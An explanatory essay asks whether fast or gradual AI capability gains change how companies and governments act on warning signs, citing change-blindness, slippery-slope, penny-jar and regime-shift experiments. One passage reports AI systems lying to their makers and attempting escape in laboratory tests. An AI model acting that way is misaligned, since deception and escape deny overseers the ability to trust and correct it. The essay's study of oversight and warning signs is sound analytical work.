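# Does the speed of AI capability gains change whether warning signs are acted on?

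## What does it mean for capabilities to rise fast, and for a warning to be acted on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have gained new abilities quickly in the 2020s. In 2023 the best of them could complete pieces of AI research that take a human expert seconds. By 2026 they could complete pieces that take hours or days (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Some of the new abilities carry risks. A system that finds weaknesses in software can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them. The companies that build AI and the governments that oversee them therefore have to deal with warning signs, which are observations that should raise the estimated risk, whether or not harm has occurred.

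People who study the subject disagree about whether faster progress makes institutions more or less likely to act on warning signs. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on which AI incidents might move governments to act, raises the opposite worry that gradual change can lead to "frog boiling", in which a society gets used to each new normal and misses what the changes add up to.

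### Three meanings of "fast"

Capability means what an AI system can do, as shown in tests or in use. A fast rise in capability can mean a high average rate of improvement, a jump above the trend, or a sudden change in what outsiders can see.

The average rate is how much capability rises per unit of time over months or years. Analysts often give it as a doubling time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a UK government assessment that AI's hacking capabilities double every four months, down from an earlier figure of eight. A quantity grows a little under threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months and eightfold if it doubles every four, and the growth can be smooth in either case.

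A jump is a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted, arriving at one moment such as a model's release. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological history that the research group updated until 2020, measures jumps in years of progress. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so it has reached that level 95 years early. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, though the group had picked trends that looked likely to contain them. The strength of chess programs showed no such jump between 1984 and 2018, and image recognition did not show one with AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the current boom in the field.

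Ten years is a high bar for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses months instead. The research institute combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On a measure that doubles every four months, a seven-month lead would mean more than three times the expected value.

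Outsiders see neither the rate nor the jump directly. Companies use new models internally first, and as Chan and colleagues point out, a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing. In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos, which it had not yet released, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The company already knew about the capability when a few officials were learning of it, and most of the people whose networks it might threaten had not heard of it.

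Measurement can also hide a jump in capability. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had looked alike partly because scores on several of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to the maximum. Harder tests later revealed a gap. The visible change can also exceed the change in capability. In May 2026 the count of serious software flaws from 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, after companies had begun using Mythos Preview to search their own code. But Anthropic had backed that search with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, allowed that the model may mainly have alerted people to "things that were already becoming true". Wiblin added that the right response depends much more on how capable the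 models are and where the trend is heading than on the size of the latest step.

An invented example shows how the three meanings can differ. Three developers test their best model every quarter on the same scale, while outsiders can test only released models.

| Developer | Scores inside the company | Scores outsiders can see | Average gain per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 10 |
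| B | 10, 11, 12, 22, 23 | 10, 11, 12, 22, 23 | 3.25 |
| C | 10, 13, 16, 19, 22 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 22 | 3 |

Developer A has by far the highest rate of gain and no jump. It gains as much every quarter as Developer B gains in the one quarter when B jumps, but none of A's releases would surprise anyone who had followed the earlier ones. Developer B is slow, but it scores 22 where its trend predicted 13, which is nine quarters early by AI Impacts' method. Developer C is the slowest and never leaves its trend, but outsiders see a bigger leap from C than from B.

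Chan and colleagues describe the AI progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady", which is A's pattern. Mythos Preview combined a steep trend with a jump and a sudden disclosure, so we can't tell from the reaction alone whether people were responding to the trend, the jump or the disclosure.

### From warning sign to action

A warning shot is one kind of warning sign, a conspicuous AI-caused incident that falls short of catastrophe but could prompt preventive action. A worrying test score that only specialists read is a warning sign but not a warning shot.

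Some writers define a warning shot by its effect. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) counted an event as a warning shot if it substantially changed the attitude of a substantial fraction of the relevant people, including governments and AI researchers. On that definition warning shots change minds by construction, so nobody can test whether they do. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to this circularity and adds that an AI that tries and fails to deceive people will look amateurish, perhaps even adorable, so those who say they are waiting for a warning shot may not recognise one. It is cleaner to define the shot by the incident and treat the change in people's minds separately. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* offers a term for that change, which applies whether it is sudden or gradual and whether an AI failure or a book caused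 it.

An institutional response is a change in what a company, regulator or government does because of a warning sign, not just in what people think or say about it. For a response to do any good, someone must notice the sign, someone must interpret it as dangerous, a person or body with the authority must decide to act, and the measure must take effect in time. According to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, the management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman proposed a similar sequence of recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation for damaging events that leaders could have foreseen. The four steps here split recognition into noticing and interpreting, because people can see a fact without understanding what it means.

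Whether people notice a warning depends less on its technical seriousness than one might expect. In 2015 a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, and the operator suspended deliveries. The second attack did no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls, but it led to queues at petrol stations, panic buying and White House involvement, while the Ukrainian attack got little attention outside the security community. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that attacks get noticed when they disrupt everyday life. The comparison is loose, since Americans had more reason to care about their own fuel supply.

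Bazerman was slow to interpret a warning sign when, as an expert in a court case, he came under pressure to alter his testimony. Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014) recounts that he took six weeks to realise that this might be witness tampering and had called for decisive action. He realised it only when he read that another expert had faced the same pressure. He wondered whether he had failed to notice the problem or had noticed it and failed to act, and thought the answer often lies "somewhere in the middle".

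*Will there be warning shots?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the dangers of superhuman AI, describes a similar response to signs of misbehaviour in AI. Around 2010, people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the page describes the reaction as "more or less, a collective shrug". Observers pointed out that the attempts were rare, that the scenarios were contrived and that the models may have been playing a role. They had noticed the signs but judged them harmless, and such a judgment can be correct.

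Acting on a warning sign doesn't mean the warning was right, and judgments about whether it was right can also change long after the event. In 2019 OpenAI temporarily held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The company later called this "outsized caution" and attributed it to its old view of AGI as a sudden breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes that account. He says OpenAI released the model in stages, which many safety experts thought sensible given what they knew at the time.

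The decision stage can fail even when nobody doubts the danger. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, but, as *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes, societies have done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or clean the air in buildings before the next pandemic. A warning sign can also lead decision-makers to expand the use of a dangerous capability. For example, military commanders who see language models speed up targeting fivefold have a reason to buy more of them.

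The response lag is the time between noticing a warning sign and having an effective measure in force, and it varies widely between fields. Chan and colleagues note that in cybersecurity, defence may move at the speed of AI along with attack. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. The kind of warning sign that should prompt a response also differs between fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policy start from demonstrations of a dangerous capability, without waiting for widespread use, while policy on jobs and education can wait for measurable effects on employment and wages.

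The chance that a warning sign leads to an effective measure is the product of its chances of clearing each stage, given that it cleared the earlier ones. A sign with a 90% chance at each of three stages and a 10% chance at the fourth clears all four about 7% of the time. A high chance at one stage does little to make up for a very low chance at another, which is why the disagreement about speed is over which stage has the very low chance.

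### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that people fail to notice and read warning signs when gains are gradual, because each model differs little from the last, people compare it with what they have just got used to rather than a fixed baseline, and there is no particular day when they have to make a decision. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* illustrates this with armed robots. Drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024, quadcopters hunted people in Ukraine from 2024, and in April 2026 Ukraine captured a position with unmanned machines alone. None of these steps became a moment of worldwide alarm. However, the gradual pace may not be the reason, since a country at war has grounds to welcome machines that reduce casualties among its soldiers.

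*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives a more everyday example. A young person in Rome ate pizza several times a week despite knowing it was unhealthy, but changed the habit almost immediately after a routine blood test showed high levels of fat. The harm had built up slowly, but the test revealed it suddenly, which suggests that disclosing a gradual change can sometimes prompt action as a sudden change would.

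*Warning shots a theory* disputes that a shock is necessary. It reports from more than 15 years' experience that concern about AI has kept growing, and very fast since the start of 2026, without any catastrophe. It argues that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before they had seen one explode, and that politicians who understand that AI threatens their own lives will act in the same way. This contradicts the view that people must fail to read gradual change as a warning. But the essay's evidence is about how worried people are, which is still two stages short of a measure in force.

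The rival prediction is that fast gains cause a failure at the last stage, when everyone sees the danger but the measure comes too late. Chan and colleagues estimate the effect in an extreme case, in which AI takes over all AI research. If current estimates of the returns to research hold and nothing else slows the work, progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. If a law then took a year to go from first notice to enforcement, AI would meanwhile make about ten years' worth of progress at today's pace. In 17 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants raised the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. One participant disagreed, arguing that the automation of research is already under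 way and is "much more gradual" than people imagine.

The two predictions can both be true, because they concern different stages and, in practice, different meanings of "fast". The prediction that attention will dull mostly depends on a lack of jumps and disclosures, while the prediction that measures will come late mostly depends on the average rate of progress. The worst case for both would be a steep, smooth rise that a company keeps secret, since no sudden change would alarm people and laws would struggle to keep up. The same tension appears in the older debate over whether it would be better for AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, to be long or short.

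Evidence that gradual change dulls attention would come from comparisons in which the total change is equal and only its timing differs. People might overlook or excuse in small steps what they would catch or condemn all at once, and regulators might act after a sudden jump but not after an equal gain spread over a year. Rules that institutions adopted because of a trend alone would count against this prediction. Evidence that fast change makes measures late would come from cases in which people noticed the warning, understood it and decided to act, but their measures still came too late. This prediction depends largely on response times staying the same when events speed up, so it would be much weaker if frightened institutions could cut them from years to weeks. Advance planning would also weaken it, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare measures now and activate them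 as evidence comes in.

No controlled experiment has tested whether the speed of capability gains changes how whole institutions respond to warnings. Such an experiment would need many comparable governments or companies, all facing a real danger and randomly assigned to either a steady rise in capability or a jump of the same total size. But there is only one history of AI, which every government watches at the same time, and each event changes how institutions treat the next. Laboratory experiments can control the speed of a change exactly, but their subjects are individuals with little at stake. Historical cases involve real institutions, but the speed of the change is hard to separate from its visibility, its death toll and the politics of the day. These cases are also a skewed sample, because when people heed a warning early, there is often no disaster to investigate.

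## Do people notice gradual changes less than sudden ones?

The fear that steady AI progress will dull attention rests on the belief that people overlook gradual changes they would notice if they happened suddenly. Psychologists have tested this belief most directly for vision, by altering pictures while volunteers look at them. The volunteers miss slow changes far more often than instant ones. Whether companies and governments would do the same depends largely on why the volunteers miss slow changes.

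### Thresholds and sudden signals

A just noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect. According to Weber's law, it is a constant fraction of the level from which the person starts:

just noticeable difference = *k* × starting level

The rule goes back to early experiments in which people compared weights, and *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* ranks it among the best-documented findings about the senses. *Testing the validity of online psychophysical measurement of body image perception* uses 5% as an example of the constant *k*, the Weber fraction. At that value, a person holding 100 grams would need an extra 5 grams to notice a difference, and a person holding 1,000 grams would need an extra 50.

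The law concerns comparisons, so whether someone notices a gradual change depends on what they compare it with. Suppose a load of 1,000 grams grows by 2% a day. Someone who compares each day's load only with the previous day's never encounters a difference of 5%, although the load doubles in 35 days. Someone who compares each day's load with a copy of the original will notice on the third day, when the growing load reaches 1,061 grams. The first person is using a moving baseline, a reference point that follows recent experience, while the second is using a fixed baseline. In practice, people sometimes detect differences below the threshold, so even the daily comparisons offer 35 weak chances to notice a change.

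Apart from its size, a sudden change draws attention because it produces a brief flicker or movement at one spot, which vision researchers call a transient. People can miss even a large, sudden change if something else hides the transient or competes with it. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) reviews experiments in which people overlooked changes that coincided with an eye movement, a film cut or a blank screen lasting a tenth of a second. People also missed many changes when a few shapes flashed up elsewhere in the picture without covering the change.

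Psychologists call the failure to notice a visible change "change blindness", and they had previously assumed that it required a visual interruption. Simons and colleagues tested whether people would also miss a change simply because it was slow.

### Changes that unfold over seconds

The researchers first checked that their changes were easy to see. Nine people looked at each photograph for a quarter of a second before an altered version replaced it, and they noticed 97% of the changes in which an object appeared or disappeared and 92% of those in which something changed colour.

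New groups of 11 to 13 people then searched for the same changes under harder conditions. Some watched a 12-second film in which the original photograph slowly dissolved into the altered one. Others saw the original for just over 11 seconds, then a blank grey screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered version. Everyone clicked where they thought the change had happened. To measure how often people would click the right place by luck, the researchers also showed some people a single picture and asked them to guess what might change.

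| Type of change | Instant | Gradual, over 12 seconds | Hidden by a blank screen | Guessing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| Object changes colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

Spreading a change over 12 seconds cut detection by about a third for objects and two-thirds for colours. The viewers knew something would change and were looking for it. The true detection rates are probably lower, because some correct clicks were guesses. If viewers guessed right a fifth of the time when they saw nothing, they saw only about 14% of the gradual colour changes and 26% of the interrupted ones.

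Gradual colour changes were harder to spot than interrupted ones, but the evidence was weak because each group had only 12 people and the difference was barely statistically significant. Gradual changes to objects were slightly easier to spot than interrupted ones, though that difference could easily be chance. Simons and colleagues suspected that the object changes had been too easy to spot. An object that fades into a photograph is see-through for a while, which looks wrong, whereas a car that gradually changes colour looks normal throughout.

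Faces allow a better test, since every stage between a neutral expression and a smile is plausible. In *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006) photographed scenes with three actors and changed either one actor's expression or the colour of an object. They told participants to look for a gradual change and showed them an example beforehand. Participants found about 84% of the expression changes when they were instant but only 15% when they took 12 seconds. For both faces and colours, participants found gradual changes less often than changes hidden by a blank screen, and overall about a third as often. This supports the suspicion that see-through objects helped viewers in the earlier experiment.

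The lowest detection rates come from Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*. They made 20-second cartoon clips in which a large central area, such as a car or a floor, gradually changed colour over 16 seconds, and one to three other details, such as the tilt of a rocket, changed within a second. After each clip, they asked participants what, if anything, had changed, without hinting that some changes were slow. In two runs of the experiment, participants reported 0.7% and 0.4% of the slow changes (four reports in 660 viewings), compared with 58% and 53% of the quick ones.

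Those figures overstate the usual gap. Frey and colleagues had picked clips whose slow change nobody had noticed in an earlier round, and the quick changes involved different objects. In the earlier round, with 923 people and 55 clips, viewers reported 12% of the slow changes and 44% of the quick ones. In the cleanest comparison, which used the same colours at both speeds, nobody had noticed yellow turning to orange over 16 seconds in three of the clips, but nearly 80% of new viewers noticed when the change took one second. Distraction by the quick changes doesn't explain the result either, because viewers still reported only 2.3% of the slow changes in clips without any quick ones.

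Some slow changes were easier to notice than others. Viewers almost never reported yellow turning to orange, but about a quarter reported blue turning to yellow. Blue and yellow are further apart, but every clip had the same length, so the colour also changed faster, and the speed may be what helped. People may also notice when a colour turns into one with a different name. An object changing from purple to orange was pink for a few moments, and the viewers who noticed that change often mentioned pink.

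### Why people miss them

A slow change produces no strong transient (an abrupt visual signal), so nothing draws the viewer's eye while it happens. That doesn't explain why people fail to realise afterwards that an object used to be a different colour. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, examined what viewers still remembered. As soon as a clip ended, they covered the object, then showed it again in some colour and asked whether that matched its colour just before. The cover was either plain grey, which left the viewer's briefest visual memory intact, or a busy cartoon picture, which erased it.

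After the grey cover, people accepted the final colour more often than the starting one. After the cartoon cover, they accepted the starting, middle and final colours about equally often, but were much less likely to accept a colour from the opposite side of the colour wheel. So viewers seem to have a precise memory of the object that is too short-lived to preserve the starting colour, and a longer-lasting memory that is too vague to distinguish yellow from orange. Comparing the two memories would not reveal the change. The difference between the covers was statistically clear in the first experiment but not in the second, where the cover filled the whole screen.

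Poor memory is unlikely to be the whole reason people miss gradual changes. About three-quarters of viewers missed a slow change between blue and yellow in the group's earlier clips, even though a vague memory is enough to tell those colours apart. Some of them probably had the information they needed but never compared the colours.

People's memory of a scene can also shift as the scene changes. In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated a scene one degree at a time, with a short blank between views. Half the participants remained unaware of the change even after 48 degrees, according to Berberian, Chambaron-Ginhac and Cleeremans (2010) in *Action blindness in response to gradual changes*. But when the original view returned after 20 or 30 degrees of unnoticed rotation, most people saw the difference. Their memory had updated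 with the scene, so the original view now looked new. This moving baseline hid a difference that the same people could easily see when it came in one step.

The newest experiments suggest that perception lags behind gradual changes. In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) showed people a cartoon couch that changed colour for up to 40 seconds, then asked them to pick its current colour from a wheel. People tended to choose a colour that the couch had shown earlier, and the error grew as the couch's colour moved further from where it started. Those who watched longest chose colours that were about 13 seconds out of date in one experiment and about 27 seconds in another. Frey and Whitney attribute this to serial dependence, the visual system's tendency to blend what a person sees now with what they saw a moment ago. This tendency is usually helpful because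 the light in a room changes more often than the colour of a couch.

In the experiment with the larger lag, 78% of viewers said they had not noticed any change in the couch, though some had seen only a short part of the change. Frey and Whitney then repeated the test but replaced the couch at the last moment with a boat of the same colour. The errors shrank, and the share of people who reported a change in the couch rose from 22% to 53%. The visible break may have made them look again and realise how much the colour had changed. Some may also have meant only that the couch had turned into a boat.

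One participant in a pilot study by Simons and colleagues realised, partway through a series of gradual colour changes, that they were not catching her attention, and she found a way round the problem. From then on she studied the picture at the start of each film, closed her eyes, and opened them at the end, which turned a slow change into a sudden one. Simons and colleagues suggest that the viewers who did better with the blank screen had done something similar, because they knew they would have to remember the first picture. People who watch a change happen may instead trust that it will catch their eye.

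### From viewers to institutions

Real frogs leave gradually heated water, although the frog that stays until it dies is the usual image for a society that misses slow change. Some 19th-century experiments seemed to support the story, but the zoologist Victor Hutchison warmed frogs slowly in water and found that they jumped out when it became too hot for them, according to Gizmodo's *Frogs are not okay with being slowly boiled alive*. *Heat-Induced Hatching* cites a study of young bullfrogs that found no correlation between the speed of warming and the temperature at which well-hydrated animals tried to escape. The frogs apparently responded when they reached a fixed temperature, however gradually they had warmed.

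Institutions can also use fixed limits, and they have records. A test result recorded in 2023 is just as precise in 2026, so the memory failures that Frey and colleagues found need not affect an organisation that keeps its files. If AI's hacking capabilities keep doubling every four months, each monthly report will show a rise of only about 19%, but an analyst who compares it with the report from a year earlier will see eightfold growth. Weber's law doesn't prevent this, because readers can tell a written score of 41 from one of 42.

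But records help only if someone compares the right ones. If a company tests each model against the one before it, the baseline keeps moving even though the results are written down. Comparing AI models over long periods is also difficult because they become too capable for the existing tests, and results from harder tests aren't comparable with the old results unless someone links them, as Epoch AI did in its hacking index.

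An institution also has more than one person watching. If 20 people each had an independent 12% chance of noticing a slow change, the average in the large round of cartoon clips, the chance that at least one of them noticed would be 92%. In practice, people share blind spots. About a quarter of viewers noticed blue turning to yellow overall, but in at least two of the 11 pictures, none of the roughly 14 viewers did. If every viewer had had the same independent chance, they would all have missed the change in only about one picture in 50.

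Whether people notice a gradual change also depends on what they expect. Berberian and colleagues had students rebuild a pattern of 12 dots from memory 16 times over about 40 minutes. The pattern turned by two degrees each time. Of 15 students who had been told it would stay the same, 11 noticed no change after a total of 30 degrees, though all 15 noticed when the same turn came in one step. In a group that expected a different pattern each time, all 15 reported a change. Some of them may only have been repeating what the researchers had told them, since just two recognised the change as a rotation.

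Governments and AI companies are more like the students who expected a change, because nobody in the field expects the next model to be the same as the last. But expecting a change may not be enough to notice it. The people who searched for changes in photographs and faces knew that one was coming, and they still missed most of the gradual changes in colour and expression. An official who knows that models are improving may likewise not know which ability to check.

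Berberian and colleagues also found that the students' own reconstructions rotated with the pattern, by about 23 degrees on average in the group that expected no change. The researchers detected no difference between students who had noticed the rotation and those who had not, so students could adjust to the new pattern without realising it had changed. Staff who use AI every day could similarly adjust without noticing as they give each new model slightly larger tasks, but no experiment of this kind has followed people at work for months.

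The difference in time scale further weakens the comparison. The changes in these experiments took between 12 seconds and 40 minutes, while AI capabilities rise over months and years. Serial dependence that reaches back half a minute cannot explain why a regulator overlooks a two-year trend. Simons and colleagues set aside extremely slow changes, such as grass growing, because nobody can see them happening, even if people later notice that something has changed. Noticing changes that slow depends on memory, records and the decision to look back.

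A product launch or an alarming headline can draw an institution's attention roughly as a flicker on a screen draws a viewer's. But people missed abrupt changes in pictures when something else flashed at the same moment. If the comparison holds, officials might miss even a sudden jump in AI capability if it came in a week full of other news.

The volunteers also had no reason to want to miss a change. They earned a few dollars or some course credit whether or not the picture changed, whereas a company that notices a dangerous ability in its own model may have to delay a sale. The experiments test only whether people notice, which is the first of the four stages between a warning sign and an effective measure. Many AI trends are public, and the people responsible have read the figures. They may still decide that each increase is too small to worry about, and experiments on colours and faces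 cannot show whether small steps make that decision more likely.

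## Do people judge the same outcome more leniently when it arrives in steps?

If people judge a situation by comparing it with the previous one, they should excuse a danger that grows in small steps more readily than the same danger arriving all at once. The best-known experiments found this, but one of the two researchers who published them no longer believes the result. Sounder evidence suggests that people's standards shift with recent experience, though they sometimes shift after a sudden change too.

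### Watchdogs and a jar of pennies

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, gave volunteers a job like an auditor's. In each of 16 rounds, a volunteer saw a photograph of a jar of pennies and an estimate of how much money it held. The volunteer could either reject the estimate or approve it by signing a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. Volunteers earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so higher estimates paid more. But the computer checked a random tenth of the decisions and charged volunteers $5 if it found they had approved an estimate that was more than 10% off.

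The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to about $14. The other group saw estimates climb by about 40 cents a round to the same level. Both groups then judged six identical estimates of about $14. The gradual group approved 52% of them, and the abrupt group approved 24%.

Approving an inflated estimate of $14 earned the volunteer 56 cents but carried an average penalty of 50 cents, leaving an average gain of only 6 cents. Later experiments tested whether the difference between the groups would disappear under different payments.

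| People | What the volunteers earned | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | More for approving higher estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 74 | The same (first two $14 estimates only) | 43% | 12% |
| 73 | The same | 56% | 32% |
| 75 | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

The group of 74 also made their own estimates at the end and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise gave an average estimate of $11.14, compared with $10.23 in the abrupt group. So the rising estimates seem to have changed what people believed about the jar, which is a failure to notice rather than a lenient judgment. But someone who believed the jar held $11.14 should still have rejected an estimate of $14, which was 26% higher. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the gradual rise also made people more tolerant of estimates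 they had reason to doubt. That would be a small-scale version of normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad has followed.

In the first three experiments, approval in the gradual group more than doubled between the first $14 estimate and the second, in one case from 26% to 61%. This is puzzling because the group had seen the estimate go from $13.59 to $14.02 and then to $14.01, which gave them no obvious reason to become so much more lenient at that moment. Such a rise would be easier to explain in the abrupt group, whose members had just had a shock and might well have relented a round later.

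### Can anyone rely on the result?

On the website Many Co-Authors, Francesca Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers. The site lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four of this paper's experiments. Max Bazerman reports there that he never had the raw data and lacks the data needed to reproduce the published results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that the replication did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

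Data Colada's *Clusterfake* was the first of four blog posts setting out evidence of fraud in four other studies that Gino co-wrote. Harvard Business School investigated for 18 months and concluded that she had committed academic misconduct, according to The Harvard Crimson. Its report became public because she sued. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) uses the report to compare one study's original data with the published version, and shows which values were changed.

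Gino denies the allegations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against the university. The judge did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked him to reconsider one of the claims (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

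None of the four disputed studies comes from the penny-jar paper, so the findings against Gino don't show that its data are false. The failed replication matters more, because it would count against the result no matter who collected the original data. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* also failed to reproduce work by the same pair, on how luck affects people's judgments of whether someone else behaved ethically. Without raw data or a successful replication, the penny-jar experiments are no longer good evidence that watchdogs excuse gradual misconduct.

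### Sliding or leaping into misconduct

Other researchers have studied people's own misconduct, with conflicting results. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) tested whether small temptations make people more likely to give in to large ones. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems in three rounds, checked their own answers and took their earnings from an envelope. The students didn't know that a code linked each worksheet to its answer sheet, so the researchers could later tell who had taken too much.

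Welsh and colleagues paid one group of students 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. A second group earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50 per answer, while a third earned $2.50 throughout. The students whose pay rose gradually cheated at about twice the rate of the others. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find justifications that keep them from feeling guilty. Cheating for a few cents is easy to justify, and people can then reuse the same excuse for larger sums. In another experiment, the researchers prevented the cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand.

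Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in four experiments on bribery, reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. In the first, which Jacobs describes in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for a public contract. Some could first invite the official in charge to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in the bidding, and later offer him a private holiday for a bigger advantage. Others could offer the holiday straight away, and their odds of offering it were 4.82 times higher.

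Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of the gradual group had offered the holiday, odds 4.82 times as high would mean that about 55% of the abrupt group did. The result held in a larger online version and in one with a real cash prize. The participants knew the severe bribe was unethical, and the researchers suggest that people can reconcile a single serious act with a good opinion of themselves more easily than two acts in a row.

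The two sets of results may be compatible, because small steps may make misconduct easier if the first one seems innocent and harder if each one forces people to admit they are doing wrong. Overpaying oneself by a few cents hardly feels like theft, but a banquet for the official who awards the contract already looks like a bribe. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying how innocent the first step looks within one experiment of either kind.

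*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) supports Welsh and colleagues. Across its six experiments, gradual change was among the factors that helped people move from occasional to continuous cheating. However, this field has had more than one problem with its data. Dan Ariely, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, supervised an earlier field study that contained fabricated data. Data Colada says it does not know for sure who fabricated the data, and Ariely has denied doing so.

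Staff at an AI company who are deciding whether to relax their own safety rules are in a similar position to the students in these experiments, and the evidence for that situation is mixed. A regulator watching the company is more like the volunteers with the penny jar, and the main evidence that such observers are more lenient when an outcome arrives in steps no longer holds up.

### Reading evidence in a fast-changing world

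Judging a danger also means deciding how much new evidence should change one's mind. Massey and Wu studied this in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005) with two simulated urns, one containing mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. The computer starts by drawing from the red urn. Before each draw it may switch to the blue urn, and if it does, it stays there. Volunteers see only the balls drawn, and after each one they estimate the probability that the computer has switched urns.

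The correct estimate depends on how different the urns are and how likely a switch is, and the researchers told the volunteers both. Suppose the first two balls are blue. The computer may have switched before the first ball, before the second, or not at all. Each figure below is the chance of one of these histories multiplied by the chance that it would produce two blue balls.

| | Similar urns (60/40), 5% chance of a switch | Different urns (90/10), 20% chance of a switch |
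|---|---|---|
| No switch | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.1444 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0064 |
| Switch before the first ball | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1620 |
| Switch before the second ball | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0114 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0144 |
| Probability that a switch has happened | 0.0294 / 0.1738 = 17% | 0.1764 / 0.1828 = 96% |

After seeing the same two balls, one person should therefore be doubtful and another almost certain. Someone who answered 60% in both cases would overreact in the first and underreact in the second. Massey and Wu call this error system neglect, because people respond mostly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produced them.

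Their 40 volunteers made this error across 12 combinations of urns and switching rates. With the clearest signals and the most frequent switches, a blue ball should typically have raised the estimate by 23 percentage points, but people raised it by only 12. With the noisiest signals and the rarest switches, it should have risen by 6 points, but people raised it by 2. Massey and Wu fitted a model to the answers and found that people behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance about 10%, so they treated a tenfold difference in the chance of a switch as roughly threefold.

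Experience does little to help people detect change. In Li, Massey and Wu (2025), *Learning to detect change*, 240 students each completed 20 trials in which they saw ten balls drawn from a pair of urns. The urns and the switching rate stayed the same for each student, who learned after every trial when the switch had happened. Students still overreacted most when signals were noisy and switches rare, and underreacted most when signals were clear and switches common. Of 48 comparisons between conditions, 43 fitted the predicted pattern across all trials and 40 did in the last four. The students improved mainly where signals were clearest. Li and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen that found the same pattern when the underlying quantity changed continuously, and a 2023 experiment that found a similar pattern in decisions about prices.

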